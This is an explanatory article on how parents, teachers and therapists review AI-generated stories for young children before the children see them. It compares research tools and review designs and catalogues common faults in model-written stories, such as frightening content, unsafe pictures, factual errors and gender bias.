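# Adult Review of AI-Generated Stories for Young Children

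## What does it mean for an adult to review an AI-written story?

Adult review of AI-generated stories means a parent, teacher or therapist checks the text and pictures that generative AI has made before a young child sees or hears them. The software lets the adult read the draft, rewrite parts of it, ask for new pictures and decide whether the child gets the story. Most of the tools researchers have studied are prototypes, though families can also buy AI-written stories through consumer apps. The children are mostly between 3 and 8 years old.

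*AutiHero* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented example to show how its story-making system works. A father has an 8-year-old autistic daughter who often argues with her friends because she finds it hard to take turns. He enters "taking turns during playtime" into the program and picks firefighters, one of her interests, as the theme. Three minutes later he has an illustrated story about her and her friend Max, set at the playground she knows. Reading it through, he notices that the pattern on Max's clothes is wrong on one page, so he has the program redo that picture. He also rewrites one of Max's lines because it sounds unnatural. He is satisfied with the rest, and that evening he and his daughter read the story together on a tablet.

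He inspected the material before his daughter saw it, which is called pre-use review. He edited the dialogue by hand and regenerated the picture, meaning he asked the model to produce it again. The unit of review is the smallest piece that an adult can accept or reject separately. Here, he could change a single line or picture on its own. If the program's unit had been the whole story, he would have had to choose between keeping the wrong clothes and starting over.

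In the scenario, the father approves the story by opening it with his daughter; he doesn't have to press an "approve" button. Some tools, however, require explicit approval. *StoryEcho* (2026) describes a system that tells stories to preschool children who are picky eaters. The system first checks each story automatically. The parent then reads the story, regenerates anything that seems unsuitable, and confirms it before the child begins. A step that withholds the story until an adult confirms it is called an approval gate.

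### What the models produce

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text which words tend to follow which. It produces new text from a written instruction, called a prompt. An image model turns a description into a picture, sometimes using photographs as a guide. In AutiHero, the language model writes the pages, then describes who is in each scene, what they are doing and what they look like. The image model draws each page from that description, guided by stylised versions of the family's own photos. Max can therefore appear in the wrong clothes on a page whose text is fine, so the adult has to check the text, the picture and whether the two match.

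The software builds a session from a story scaffold, which consists of the plan, script, questions and picture descriptions written by the model. *A Demonstration of AI Personalized Interactive Fiction for Young Children* (Lesner, Murayama and colleagues, 2024) includes part of one. A child picked six topics, and the language model wrote a story about talking farm animals who hold their own Olympics. Each scene has a block of text followed by labelled lines. An ACTION line becomes a button that the child presses to go on, a PICTURE line goes to the image model, and a MUSIC line goes to a model that composes music.

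In the second scene, a snake appears out of nowhere, offers Pablo the panda a shortcut to victory and tells him to keep it secret. Pablo ignores his friends' warnings and follows the snake. The story may turn out to be good, but the parent of a 4-year-old might first want to decide whether a stranger who asks for secrecy belongs in it, and could do so from the scaffold.

A scaffold can be much larger than the part any one child sees. Lesner and colleagues calculate that a story with 32 possible paths of 15 scenes each takes 528 requests to AI models, but a child who plays it once follows only one path.

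*ELLA* (2026) uses a much smaller scaffold for a home robot that tells stories to children aged 4 to 6 to teach them new words. One run of a language model produces a 200-word story that uses the target word at least three times and explains it in terms a child can follow. Another run turns the story into a script and adds exactly three questions. The robot first asks an easy question, such as whether the child liked the story, then asks about an event in it, and then prompts the child to use the new word in a different setting. The model generates two follow-up questions live for both the recall question and the vocabulary question, so an adult who had read the whole script in advance would have seen only three of the seven questions.

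### Four points at which an adult can act

Pre-use review is one of four ways for an adult to get involved. Before the program writes a story, the adult can set limits, such as a topic, a reading level or subjects to leave out. These limits apply to every story that follows, but setting them doesn't show whether a particular story has kept to them. Once there is a draft, the adult can review it. This is the only one of the four in which someone looks at the actual words and pictures before the child sees them. An adult can also sit with the child during the story. Someone reading aloud can skip a line, or stop to explain that the snake was wrong to ask for secrecy, though by then the child is looking at the same page. Afterwards, the adult can read a record of the session, which is too late for the story the child has just heard and is useful mainly for changing the next one.

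Fewer parents sit beside their children online as the children get older. *Child development ages, stages and online behaviour* (2024), an evidence review by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reports that 56% of parents of children up to 5 supervise online use by sitting beside the child and watching or helping. The figure is 44% for ages 6 and 7, and 29% for ages 8 and 9. More parents stay nearby and check regularly, at 70% for the youngest group and 80% for ages 6 and 7. These figures cover online use in general, not stories in particular, but a tool that relies on an adult sitting beside the child will probably have one less often as the child gets older.

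One early system, *StoryBuddy* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), involved parents at all four points. It was a web program that read picture books aloud and asked the child questions about them. The stories came from existing books, and the model wrote only the questions. Before reading, a parent could choose among seven types of question, such as those about characters, feelings or causes. The parent could then choose which of the model's questions to keep and reword any of them. During reading, the parent could pick from suggested questions or leave both the reading and the questioning to a chatbot. Afterwards, a dashboard showed the child's attempts at each question and the child's accuracy over a session or a week.

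StoryBuddy offered parents a review step but did not require their approval. They could skip all of the preparation and click straight through to the story, and the software would use its own top-ranked question for each page.

Zhang and colleagues tried the program with 12 parents, each paired with their child aged 3 to 8. Each pair spent about an hour on a video call and read two books, one together and one with the chatbot in charge. When setting up the chatbot, six parents kept the original question types and six changed some. In the shared reading, seven parents chose questions they thought their child would understand, while two asked every question on every page in the order given. Five parents never asked the suggested follow-ups.

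Every parent in the study had at least a bachelor's degree, yet six of them, half the group, left an optional setting unchanged even with a researcher on the line. The study can't show whether this was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, because the defaults may have suited those parents and nobody had planted a bad question for them to find. Comments from four other parents, who had helped to design the program, also suggest limited demand for detailed control. Three were happy to choose question types but had little wish to edit individual questions. The fourth wanted to edit them but expected that much control to overwhelm most other parents.

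### Why young children are a special case

Adults often read AI-written text that no one has approved for them. A 4-year-old's situation is different, partly because most children that age can't read. According to *Age appropriate design* (2022), the children's code from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, written information is of very limited use for children up to 5, and children aged 3 to 5 are "easily fooled by appearances". A printed notice that AI wrote the story therefore doesn't help them.

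Adults also can't rely on young children to judge what they hear. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, gave 310 young children a choice of sources on questions such as how fish breathe underwater. In the first experiment, 143 children aged 4 to 6 chose between a voice assistant, such as Alexa, and another child. For half of them, the assistant had the real explanation (fish take in water through their gills), and for the other half it had an empty one (fish breathe under the water and don't live on land). On the first question, more children sided with the assistant than with the other child, and the quality of the explanation made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, a teacher took the other child's place, and the children again preferred the assistant. The topic was science and an experimenter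 read out all the answers, so it is only a reasonable guess that children would be as trusting of a storytelling program that got a fact wrong.

Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, tested whether children can tell if a person or AI made a text or picture. The 37 children were aged 6 to 10, so some were older than the usual audience for AI story tools. Half of the items came from people and half from AI, and the children got 49% right, about what guessing would give. A comparison group of 49 adults got only 59% right. A parent reviewing an AI-written story already knows that AI wrote it, so they don't need this skill. The parent can contribute factual knowledge, such as how fish breathe, and knowledge of their child, such as what gave the child nightmares last week.

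Young children also find it hard to report a problem. For those up to 5, the ICO recommends an icon or sound that even the youngest will recognise as "I'm not happy" or "I need help". Using it should bring up a video or audio message that prompts the child to fetch a parent or another trusted adult, and the online tools for taking the matter further should suit parents. This guidance is about data protection, not frightening pictures, but it still relies on an adult to handle a young child's complaint, and the process starts only if the child notices that something is wrong.

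### Two older practices

Many of the tools borrow from ways of using stories that predate generative AI. A Social Story, a format devised by Carol Gray, is a short structured narrative that explains a social situation to an autistic child. According to Carol Gray Social Stories' *What is a Social Story?*, the author first gathers information about the person, then describes a personally relevant topic accurately and respectfully, following ten criteria. A sample in ASD Network's *Social Stories*, adapted from Gray's centre, is about wanting to be first in line at school. It explains that the teacher keeps track of whose day it is and tries to be fair, and that the child's next turn "gets closer every time" the class walks in a line. Gray reserves the name for stories that meet her criteria. Lee and colleagues use the broader term "social narratives" for AutiHero's stories, in which the child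 can also choose the wrong behaviour and see what happens.

Dialogic reading, which dates from the 1980s, is shared reading in which the adult asks questions and builds on the child's answers, so that the child gradually takes over telling the story. *Dialogic Reading* (2010), from the US Department of Education's evidence-review service, the What Works Clearinghouse, describes the prompts. The adult leaves a sentence for the child to finish, asks what happened in a book they have read, asks what is going on in a picture, or connects the page to something in the child's own life. The adult then evaluates the answer, expands on it and repeats the prompt. StoryBuddy's questions derive from this practice, and ELLA's recall question closely resembles one of its standard prompts.

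### Two claims for review

Developers claim that adult review makes stories safer, because the adult will stop material that doesn't suit the child. Often they also claim that it makes them better for teaching, because the adult knows what the child is ready to learn. Lesner and colleagues make both claims when they write that parental review keeps stories in line with parents' "expectations and educational goals". They had not yet run a user evaluation, which they called essential for understanding the effect on children.

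The two claims need separate evidence. To test the safety claim, a researcher can, without involving children, give adults stories with known faults and measure the detection rate, the share of those faults that the adults notice. To test the learning claim, the researcher must give some children reviewed stories and others unreviewed ones, then measure what they learned. A parent who cuts the secretive snake out of the farm story may well have made it safer, but has not obviously changed how many words the child will learn from it.

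The adult who checks the story is often the one who reads it with the child, and reading together has its own effects. Xing, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of interactive reading on young children's narrative abilities*, pooled 25 experiments with 2,886 participants aged 3 to 6. Interactive reading improved children's storytelling by 0.425 standard deviations, although results varied a lot between studies. That is a respectable effect, but it comes from talking about the book together and is not evidence that checking a draft beforehand helps. The evidence is thinner for children with disabilities. What Works Clearinghouse examined 59 studies of dialogic reading with these children and found that only two, covering 52 children, met its standards.

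A large trial of Social Stories had mixed results. Wright, Blackwell and colleagues (2024), in *Autism Spectrum Social Stories in Schools Trial 2 (ASSSIST‐2)*, randomised 87 English schools with 249 autistic children aged 4 to 11. After six months, children in the Social Stories group were meeting their individual goals more often than the others, according to teachers who knew which group each child was in. On the main measure, a questionnaire about social difficulties, the groups differed by 1.61 points, which was not statistically significant. School staff trained in Gray's method delivered the stories, and most of them already knew the child well. When an AI tool writes the first draft, its only information about the child is what the parent typed in.

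## How does a preview-and-edit tool work, step by step?

Most of the work in a preview-and-edit tool happens before the adult sees anything. For AutiHero's story about taking turns, the father typed four words and picked a theme, and the software then made the story in a series of stages using three AI models. The software checks for some faults during these stages and leaves the rest for the parent to find.

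### From the request to a finished text

Before making the first story, the parent builds a profile of the child's world, with photos and short descriptions of familiar people, places and interests. Lee and colleagues' software redrew photos of people as stylised portraits, then deleted the originals. The researchers chose a coloured-pencil look for the stories because autism specialists had warned that photographic detail can distract autistic children and that small differences from real objects can make them anxious.

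When the father submits "taking turns during playtime", the software sorts the request into one of three topics (relationships, social rules or healthy habits) and fills in a prompt written for that topic. OpenAI's language model gpt-4o then drafts the story. The prompt requires fewer than 400 words of plain, literal language, with the child as the main character and no fantasy. It also limits the model to a list of 37 words for feelings, including "proud" and "worried".

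The prompt also specifies the plot structure. After an introduction, the story presents a challenge and asks what the child should do. In this story, the girl, Alex, is playing with Max and a fire truck. If she suggests taking turns, Max smiles and the story moves on to a happy ending. If she insists on driving first, Max gets upset and she feels frustrated and sad. Another character then suggests how to put things right, Alex does so, and the story reaches the same happy ending. Every wrong choice is followed by a chance to put things right, so the child never finishes on the bad outcome.

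A component called the content validator first checks the draft automatically, without a person. It looks for language that might confuse an autistic child, such as metaphors, and checks that the story makes proper use of the child's own world, especially the chosen interest. If the draft fails on any point, the software generates it again and repeats the check until a version passes. Lee and colleagues name criteria for clarity and personal relevance but don't mention frightening events or factual mistakes.

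Next, the software simplifies any page that is too hard to read. It uses the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs from the length of the sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The software rewrites a page if it's too difficult for a fifth-grader (usually 10 or 11 years old) or contains any word above B2, the upper-intermediate level on a European scale for language learners. These limits are loose for a 5-year-old, although the children in AutiHero's field trial were 7 to 12 and read with a parent.

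The formula ignores meaning. For example, "The snake told Pablo to keep a secret," a sentence modelled on the farm story from the previous section, has eight words and ten syllables, which gives a grade of about 2.3. The software would leave the sentence unchanged, though a parent might want to change it.

The story is still in English at this stage, so another OpenAI model, gpt-4.1, translates it into Korean for the Korean families in the trial. As a guide, the software gives the model 22 sample pages that resemble the new story, drawn from 190 pages whose translations the researchers had refined by hand. The researchers didn't check the reading level again after translation, because automatic tools for Korean remain limited. The parent is therefore the first to check the words the child will hear, and parents in the trial revised the wording of about a quarter of the stories.

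### From the text to the pictures

The software uses the complete story to prepare the pictures. It writes a description of the scene on every page and lists the people, objects and places involved. It works out which of these belong in each picture, including some that aren't mentioned on that page. For example, if Max is at the playground on one page, he should probably still be there on the next.

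The software also writes a description of how each person or object looks. It uses the family's images where it has them and adapts the clothes to the story, so a character at the beach might wear a swimsuit. OpenAI's image model gpt-image-1 then draws each page from this material.

The text usually takes one to two minutes and the pictures about two more, which roughly matches the father's three-minute wait. The pictures come quickly because the model draws the pages at the same time. The pages share one description of Max, but a phrase such as "striped shirt" can produce different stripes each time, which is probably why the pattern on his clothes changed.

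The father now sees the text and pictures for the first time. He can retype a line, but he can't repaint Max's shirt, so he asks for a new picture. The software sends the image model the same descriptions as before, unless he has changed the page's text so much that they no longer fit. The new shirt may match the other pages or be wrong in a different way, so he has to check it.

### Three other designs

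The prototype by Lesner and colleagues divides the work between the adult and the software differently. The child first chooses from hundreds of emoji topics. The language model GPT-3.5 then writes an interactive story to a plan of three acts and 15 scenes, and other models supply pictures, sounds and music. The parent looks through galleries of this material and asks the software to remake anything unsuitable, as many times as necessary, before the child plays the story.

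*AI-Assisted Social Story Intervention for Special Education* (Enkhjargal, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) describes AdaptED Stories, a web application for teachers and therapists who write Social Stories for autistic children. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drafts the text, and the practitioner edits it or asks for another version. OpenAI's GPT-4o illustrates each scene only after the practitioner has explicitly approved the text. The practitioner then reviews the pictures one at a time before saving the story. Seven practitioners tested the finished system using invented pupils, so no children took part.

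*StoryEcho* describes a system that makes picture books for picky eaters aged 3 to 6. The child designs a character and picks one of four story frameworks, and the parent names a food the child dislikes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese language model, writes a 12-page book in which the character explores that food, and OpenAI's gpt-image-2 illustrates it. The software then prompts a model to check the story against written safety requirements before the parent reviews it.

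The table compares the four systems. "None described" means that the researchers' account of the system doesn't include the feature.

| | AutiHero | Interactive fiction prototype (Lesner) | AdaptED Stories | StoryEcho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a story | Parent | Child | Practitioner | Child and parent |
| Who reviews it | Parent | Parent | Practitioner | Parent |
| Automatic check | Clarity, personal relevance and reading level | None described | None described | Safety of the text and picture descriptions |
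| What the adult reviews first | Text and pictures together | Galleries of pictures, sounds and music | Text alone | The whole picture book |
| Editing by hand | Text of a page | Mentioned, without details | Text, before and after the pictures | None described |
| Smallest piece the adult can regenerate | One picture | One picture, sound or piece of music | One picture | No single page; a broader part of the story |
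| Approval gate | None described | None described | Text needs approval before the software makes pictures | Parent confirms the story before the child starts |
| Review screens hidden from the child | Yes, in a separate app | Partly, at the bottom of the story pages | None described | None described |

### What the adult can decide beforehand

An adult who can give detailed instructions at the start should have less to correct later. In AutiHero, parents supply a behaviour, an interest and a profile of the child's life. In StoryEcho, parents choose the food and the child chooses the framework. In the prototype by Lesner and colleagues, the child picks the topics and the developers have set the style and look of every story, so the parent has little influence until the draft exists.

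AdaptED Stories collects the most detail about the writing itself. For a new story, the practitioner enters a title, category, age group, situation, and preferred story and sentence lengths. The practitioner can also choose a story from a library, which came with 200 existing Social Stories, and adapt it to a particular child. For this, the software uses a profile of the child's level of understanding, interests and difficulties.

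Even so, the practitioners who tried it wanted to specify more. Several write their own stories around a problem and its solution, but the software had no setting for that. A practitioner pointed out that one child might show happiness by clapping and another by smiling slightly, whereas the pictures used generic expressions. From such comments, Enkhjargal and colleagues conclude that review is necessary but not sufficient. If the software had let the practitioners enter these preferences at the start, they would not have had to correct the draft.

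Their argument is sensible, but extra questions take time, and saving time is the main reason to use such a tool. Enkhjargal and colleagues suggest storing the answers in the child's profile so that the practitioner enters them only once. That would suit a therapist who writes many stories for the same child better than a parent who wants one story tonight.

### Text first, or everything together

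AutiHero generates the text and pictures together, so the parent waits only once. But if the father had disliked the plot, the software would have spent two minutes illustrating a story he didn't want. AdaptED Stories avoids this by stopping after the text. Its prompt specifies three to five paragraphs, each a scene with its own picture, so the practitioner knows what the image model will illustrate. However, the practitioner has to wait twice, and Enkhjargal and colleagues list slow pictures among the system's main limitations.

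Separate approval also lets the practitioner concentrate on the words without attractive pictures alongside them. Somebody still has to check the words and pictures together on the finished pages, because they may not match. The image model may leave out something in the text, as it did in a zoo story that mentioned roaring lions but showed none. The practitioner can also edit the words again after the pictures are ready, which can leave a picture out of date.

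The galleries in the prototype by Lesner and colleagues have the opposite weakness, since they contain everything except the words. In the farm story, a parent looking through the galleries would see a snake with a mischievous grin and hear suspenseful music, but wouldn't learn that the snake tells Pablo to keep their plan secret, because that is in the dialogue. The companion paper, *AI Personalized Interactive Fiction for Young Children* (2024), also describes parents giving feedback on the generated media. Lesner and colleagues mention story charts as another way to monitor the content, and the parent could also play through the story, but the review step they describe centres on the galleries.

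StoryEcho's automatic check covers the story text and the descriptions that the software sends to the image model, but not the pictures that come back. A harmless description can still produce an unsafe picture. For instance, "a child helping to cook soup" doesn't specify how close the child stands to the pot. The parent is the first person to see the pictures, and one parent in the trial noticed one of a child near boiling water.

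### Editing or regenerating

When an adult edits a line by hand, the rest of the story stays the same. Requesting a regeneration takes less effort, but the adult has to check the new material, and the amount to check depends on the unit of review. In AutiHero or AdaptED Stories, an adult who rejects one picture gets one new picture to check.

StoryEcho can't regenerate a single page, and its developers acknowledge that small faults forced parents to regenerate more of the story and wait again. One parent noticed that a story described winter melon inaccurately, an error they could have fixed in seconds with a text box. Regenerating a 12-page book to fix one page may replace 11 good pages and leave the parent with 12 new ones to read. Some parents will decide that a small mistake isn't worth the trouble. StoryEcho's developers list page-level regeneration and finer editing as future improvements.

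Hand editing suits text much better than other material, because most parents can rewrite a sentence but few can redraw a picture or compose a tune. For pictures, sound and music, parents' practical options are usually to regenerate the item or accept it. Lesner and colleagues' system diagram includes one function for retrying a request and another for editing it. Editing the request could help when a picture keeps coming out wrong, since the parent could change the instructions instead of repeating them. Lesner and colleagues also write that parents can edit story content, but they don't explain how.

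An error missed in review can also cause problems after the first reading. StoryEcho produces a series, and the software summarises earlier episodes for the model that writes the next one. If a parent misses an error about a food, the summary could carry it into later episodes. AdaptED Stories adds new stories to a library that all its practitioners share, but keeps versions personalised for one child private. A therapist may therefore open a story that a colleague approved for different children, and will need to review it again.

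### Whether the software waits for approval

StoryEcho has the clearest approval step of the four, because the parent confirms the book before the child starts reading. In AdaptED Stories, the mandatory approval comes earlier, and the software can't make pictures without it. The practitioner then reviews the pictures and saves the story, but Enkhjargal and colleagues don't describe a separate confirmation for each picture.

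Lee and colleagues split AutiHero into two apps. Parents write and edit stories in Creator, on the web, and families read them in Reader, on a tablet. A child holding the tablet therefore doesn't see the editing tools or watch a parent reject a picture. However, Lee and colleagues don't describe any step that keeps a story from the child until a parent has read it.

In the prototype by Lesner and colleagues, the parent is meant to review the story before the child reads it, but the researchers describe nothing that enforces this order. The parent opens the galleries through links at the bottom of the same story pages the child reads. The researchers put the links there "to hide them from children" but mention no password or lock, so a 5-year-old who scrolls down could presumably open the galleries and see the pictures the parent meant to replace.

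An approval gate can confirm that an adult pressed "confirm", but not how much of the story they read. StoryEcho's researchers asked caregivers after each session whether an adult had reviewed the content before the child saw it. They also asked whether the story contained anything inappropriate and, if so, whether the problem was serious enough for the caregiver to regenerate the story or stop using it. The answers depend on caregivers' honesty and memory, but they give a better picture of what happened than a record of clicks would.

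A review step also covers only the material that exists when the adult reaches it. After the child has tried the food at a meal, the parent and child record what happened, and StoryEcho uses their account to write an encouraging response and a new four-page ending. The developers describe the parent confirming the original 12 pages but don't describe a second confirmation for the ending. AdaptED Stories similarly generates a short practice activity after the child has heard the story. The practitioner is in the room and can decide not to use the activity, but can't study it the day before.

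### How branching multiplies the work

An adult can read a story with one path from beginning to end. Once the child can make choices, the adult has to read the alternatives as well. If each choice has two options and the paths never rejoin, the number of paths doubles with each choice, so five choices give 32 paths.

Lesner and colleagues use a structure of this kind, known as a time cave, in which the story keeps dividing as the child makes choices. The farm story has only one way forward in its first two scenes. In the third, Pablo finds a glowing crystal in a cave, and the child decides whether he touches it or hesitates. Each option leads to its own scene. For every new scene, the software gives the language model the story so far on that branch, so that events follow from the child's choices.

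The researchers' example has 32 paths of 15 scenes each, but fewer different scenes than the 480 that multiplying would give, because every path starts with the same opening. The number depends on where the choices fall. With five two-way choices on each path, there would be 72 different scenes if the choices came as late as possible and 351 if they came as early as possible.

Lesner and colleagues don't say how the 528 AI requests for such a story divide between text and media. If every scene needed one request each for text, a picture, a sound and music, the story would have 132 scenes. A child who played it once would see 15 of them, or about 11%. The parent can't know in advance which 15, so a full review would mean checking all 132.

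More computing power speeds up generating the story but not reading it. Lesner and colleagues report that generation could take hours without fast graphics processors running in parallel, and that using several together cut this to minutes. The parent would still have 32 endings to check. At an assumed five minutes per path, playing through them all would take two hours and 40 minutes, much of it spent rereading scenes. A chart that showed each scene once would help, but 132 scenes is still a lot to check.

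AutiHero limits branching by offering one decision and then rejoining the paths. In a story about relationships, the child chooses between one good option and two bad ones. The story has 16 pages, counting the title, the shared ending and each step on every path. A child who makes the good choice first time sees six of them. The 400-word limit covers the whole story, so a parent reading at 200 words a minute could read every branch in about two minutes. Some parents in the trial found the fixed pattern repetitive and wanted more variety, which would have given them more to review.

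Developers could also save work by generating each scene only when the child reaches it. For a child who followed one path through the farm story, the tool would then generate 15 scenes instead of 132, but the parent couldn't read any of them beforehand.

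## What goes wrong in model-written stories for young children?

Reading every page of a draft reveals some faults but not others. A parent can find a frightening monster just by reading, but has to know something about whales to notice the mistake when a story calls them fish. A parent who reads one story about a brave bear can't tell that the model almost never writes about a female one. The table sorts the common faults by what an adult needs in order to notice them.

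| Fault | What the adult needs | Visible in one story? |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening or unsafe events | To read the whole plot | Yes |
| Dangerous acts in pictures | To imagine the child copying them | Yes |
| Factual errors | To know the fact or look it up | Yes |
| Text that is too hard | To know what this child can follow | Yes |
| Pictures that contradict the text | To check each picture against its page | Yes |
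| Poor narration | To listen to the audio | Yes |
| A dull plot | To read to the end | Yes |
| Stereotypes | To compare many stories | Sometimes |
| Repeated names and plots | To remember earlier stories | No |

### Frightening and unsafe content

Films and video games have age ratings but books don't, so researchers first had to decide what makes a story unsafe for a child. *PG-STORY* (Tsai, Oraby and colleagues, 2024) sets out five categories for children under 10: profanity and slurs; sex and nudity; violence and scariness; alcohol, drugs and tobacco; and discrimination and bias. One of its sample outputs is about a hungry mule called Moe, who wanders around a city and sees eggs for sale. The next line, which any adult reader would notice, is "He grabbed a butcher knife and tried to stab him."

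Other stories are harder to judge because no single sentence is alarming. In the farm story with the snake, for example, the worry comes from the order of events. So Tsai and colleagues asked three people to rate each of 1,000 short stories and excerpts, first as a whole and then one sentence at a time. These ratings form the core of the PG-Story dataset, and a classifier labelled another 100,000 items.

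The researchers also tested two widely used filters. Perspective API estimates whether an online comment would seem toxic in a conversation, and Detoxify was trained on a collection of Wikipedia comments. Perspective API caught 68% of the profanity in a collection of unsafe text, but only 24% of the violent or scary material. Detoxify did about the same. Both filters mainly detect the language people use to attack each other online, so they may well pass a frightening story that contains no insults, such as one about a ghost waiting at the bottom of the cellar stairs.

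These percentages are rough. The test material came from social media, Wikipedia and video transcripts rather than stories, and the researchers categorized much of it using a word list. Their own classifier detected 82% of the violent or scary items, but it was trained on text from the same collection. It also flagged 52% of the children's stories that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote from 85 prompts, though parents might have flagged fewer.

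Automatically removing the danger from a story can also spoil it. In one rewrite that Tsai and colleagues count as a success, a T. rex running from a "construction mech" (a kind of robot) becomes one "chased by a construction project deadline".

Bhandari and Brennan (2023), in *Trustworthiness of Children Stories Generated by Large Language Models*, tested even older models. They compared 6,100 stories generated by OPT, LLaMA and Alpaca with 132 real ones, only 10 of which were modern. OPT and LLaMA had to continue old folk and fairy tales, and the more of a tale they received, the more toxic their text became. The old tales were themselves more toxic than the modern stories, so the models were partly copying their source. Alpaca wrote some obscene text, but only when the prompt included the title of an old story. Bhandari and Brennan used Detoxify for these measurements, so they probably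 missed much that was frightening but politely worded.

Few developers would build a story app on those models today, and a more recent study found very little offensive language. For *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs*, Shen, Gilda and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write for children from kindergarten to second grade, roughly ages 5 to 8. In each set of 1,290 stories, five or fewer contained lines such as "you're too fat" or other unpleasant material. At that rate, a family reading one story a night would come across at most one or two such stories a year. However, the researchers found these lines by examining stories with high Detoxify scores, so they too could have missed a frightening plot.

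Whether a story suits a young child also depends on what the model is told about its audience. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested how safely chatbots answer questions from children aged 7 to 11, using another model to score the answers. Hints that a child was asking raised the safety scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the child's age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. The study tested conversations with older children, not stories for young ones, but a parent who asks for a dragon story without giving the child's age may well get a scarier one.

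Pictures can be unsuitable even when the request is innocent. In August 2025 Google launched Gemini Storybook, which makes 10-page illustrated books. Publishers Weekly's *Google Launches Personalized Gemini Storybook App to Industry Concern* (2025) reports that Laura Holmes, a former Google product manager, asked for stories about mermaids and aliens and got several pictures containing nudity. Holmes founded another story app, so she isn't a neutral critic, but a parent could spot this fault without expertise.

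### Dangerous acts in pictures

A cheerful, well-drawn picture can still show a child something dangerous to copy. In the StoryEcho trial, a parent noticed a picture of a child near a boiling pot. It contained nothing violent or rude. To see the problem, an adult has to imagine their own 4-year-old doing the same thing in the kitchen.

Standard definitions of image safety can leave out pictures of children in danger. *Just a strange pic* (2025) describes comments from people who rated the safety of AI-generated images. Such pictures often upset the raters, one of whom described "a kid hanging off of a rail or roof". The researchers discuss these comments when considering what the task's safety definitions missed.

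Language models have trouble with the same sort of danger. *MinorBench* (2025) tested whether chatbots would refuse requests that are unsafe for children. Even with instructions about child users, the models struggled with unusual risks, such as tying a rope to a dog's collar so the dog can pull a child on a skateboard. The benchmark covers chat, but the same scene could appear in a picture book, where it would look fun.

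### Mistakes of fact

The StoryEcho story about winter melon gave an inaccurate description of the melon's sensory qualities. This error mattered more than it might in another book because StoryEcho prompts children to look at, smell or touch the food they have read about. A parent who had never handled a winter melon would probably have approved the page.

Pictures can be factually wrong too. In June 2026 the blogger lcamtuf bought an AI-generated children's encyclopedia that was the top seller in its Amazon category and found deformed animals in it, including some that merged with trees (*AI children's books, body horror edition*, 2026). Most similar books on sale had come out in mid-2026, so early image models don't explain the deformities. Any adult would notice an animal fused with a tree, but fewer would notice that a beetle had eight legs instead of six.

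It isn't clear how common these mistakes are. Tsai, Bhandari, Shen and their colleagues measured harmful language, and some also measured reading difficulty, but none checked the stories' facts.

### Stories that are too hard, and pictures that don't fit

Let's Story is part of Applaydu, a children's app from the game developer Gameloft and the confectionery company Ferrero. The child chooses from three plots, ten settings, ten characters and three themes, and an AI voice reads out a story written with Microsoft's AI tools. Families used Let's Story for more than 2.4 million sessions in its first six months.

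Before the launch, researchers at the University of Oxford, a partner in the project, tried the stories with families. The abstract of *'Did a robot write that?'* (Ratner, Ong and colleagues, 2025) mentions 22 parent-child pairs, but the method section describes 22 people, or eleven pairs. Five pairs were from French families, with children aged 5 to 9, and met the researchers in Paris in January 2024. The other six were from the UK and the US, with children aged 3 to 8, and took part online that June.

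Several of the French parents found the stories dense, hard to remember, and too long or too demanding for the intended ages. Some suspected that the software had translated the text from English, and one said the stories "don't sound like something originally written in French". The children paid close attention to the illustrations and often noticed that the pictures didn't match the words.

The developers then revised the story prompts, tried to match the pictures more closely to the text, and added questions for parents to ask. Parents in the second test liked the questions but still found the stories short on humour and drama, and considered them worse than books by human authors. Several children couldn't say what had happened in the story they had just heard. Some pictures left out central events or showed the wrong objects.

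Ratner and colleagues don't say how many families made each complaint, and the models they tested are now more than two years old. Still, the researchers were helping to develop the app, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults. Their results also suggest that adult review alone can miss stories that are too complicated, because a parent may find a story clear and discover the problem only when the child can't retell it.

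The families also disliked the narration. French parents called the voice "robotic" or "flat", and it led one child to ask whether a robot had written the story. In the second test, an American accent put off British families, while American families found the same narration "too British". An adult reviewer can find these problems only by playing the audio.

Shen and colleagues report that even later, large models often failed to keep the language simple enough. They started from 2,580 stories that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had written for a course in early reading. One unsuitable story from the small models they trained used "spectacle", "insatiable" and "peculiar". With the best training method, the small models' stories averaged between 2.3 and 2.7 on the Spache formula, which estimates a US school grade from the text. That may suit a second-grader, who is usually 7 or 8, but the researchers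 acknowledge that it's still too hard for younger children. The problem is worse for a child reading alone, because a parent reading aloud can explain difficult words.

Mismatched pictures also persisted. For AdaptED Stories, two evaluators compared every picture with its text. Besides the zoo story with no visible lions, Enkhjargal and colleagues discuss one about a visit to a barbershop that the text describes as busy but welcoming. They use it to argue that people in the background should fit the story's mood. That matters in a Social Story, which may be preparing a nervous child for a real haircut. An adult could check that the barber, the chair and the child were present and still miss unfriendly faces in the background.

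Some faults appear only in the pictures. Gemini Storybook drew some children with their heads on backwards when Publishers Weekly tried it. A technology journalist quoted in the magazine's article found that characters changed appearance between scenes or disappeared without explanation. A parent has to remember who was on the previous page to notice that a character is missing.

### Stereotypes that show up only in numbers

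Gender bias in model-written stories becomes visible only when somebody counts across many stories, because no single story about a male bear is biased. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) of the University of Washington gave six models the start of a story in which an animal says "I must go to the river" and arrives there, and the models continued it in up to three sentences. The researchers varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the place (river, farm, kitchen or store) and the randomness setting, and ran each combination 50 times, which produced 23,800 short stories. Software then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal, and its answers closely matched the researchers' own labels on a sample of 200.

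The animal was female in 2.2% of the stories and male in 40.6%. In the other 57.2%, the model used "it" or repeated a name such as "the pig". Only two stories used "they" for a single animal. The comparison figures come from an earlier survey in which 1,327 people completed almost the same story.

| Writer | Female | Male | No gender given |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
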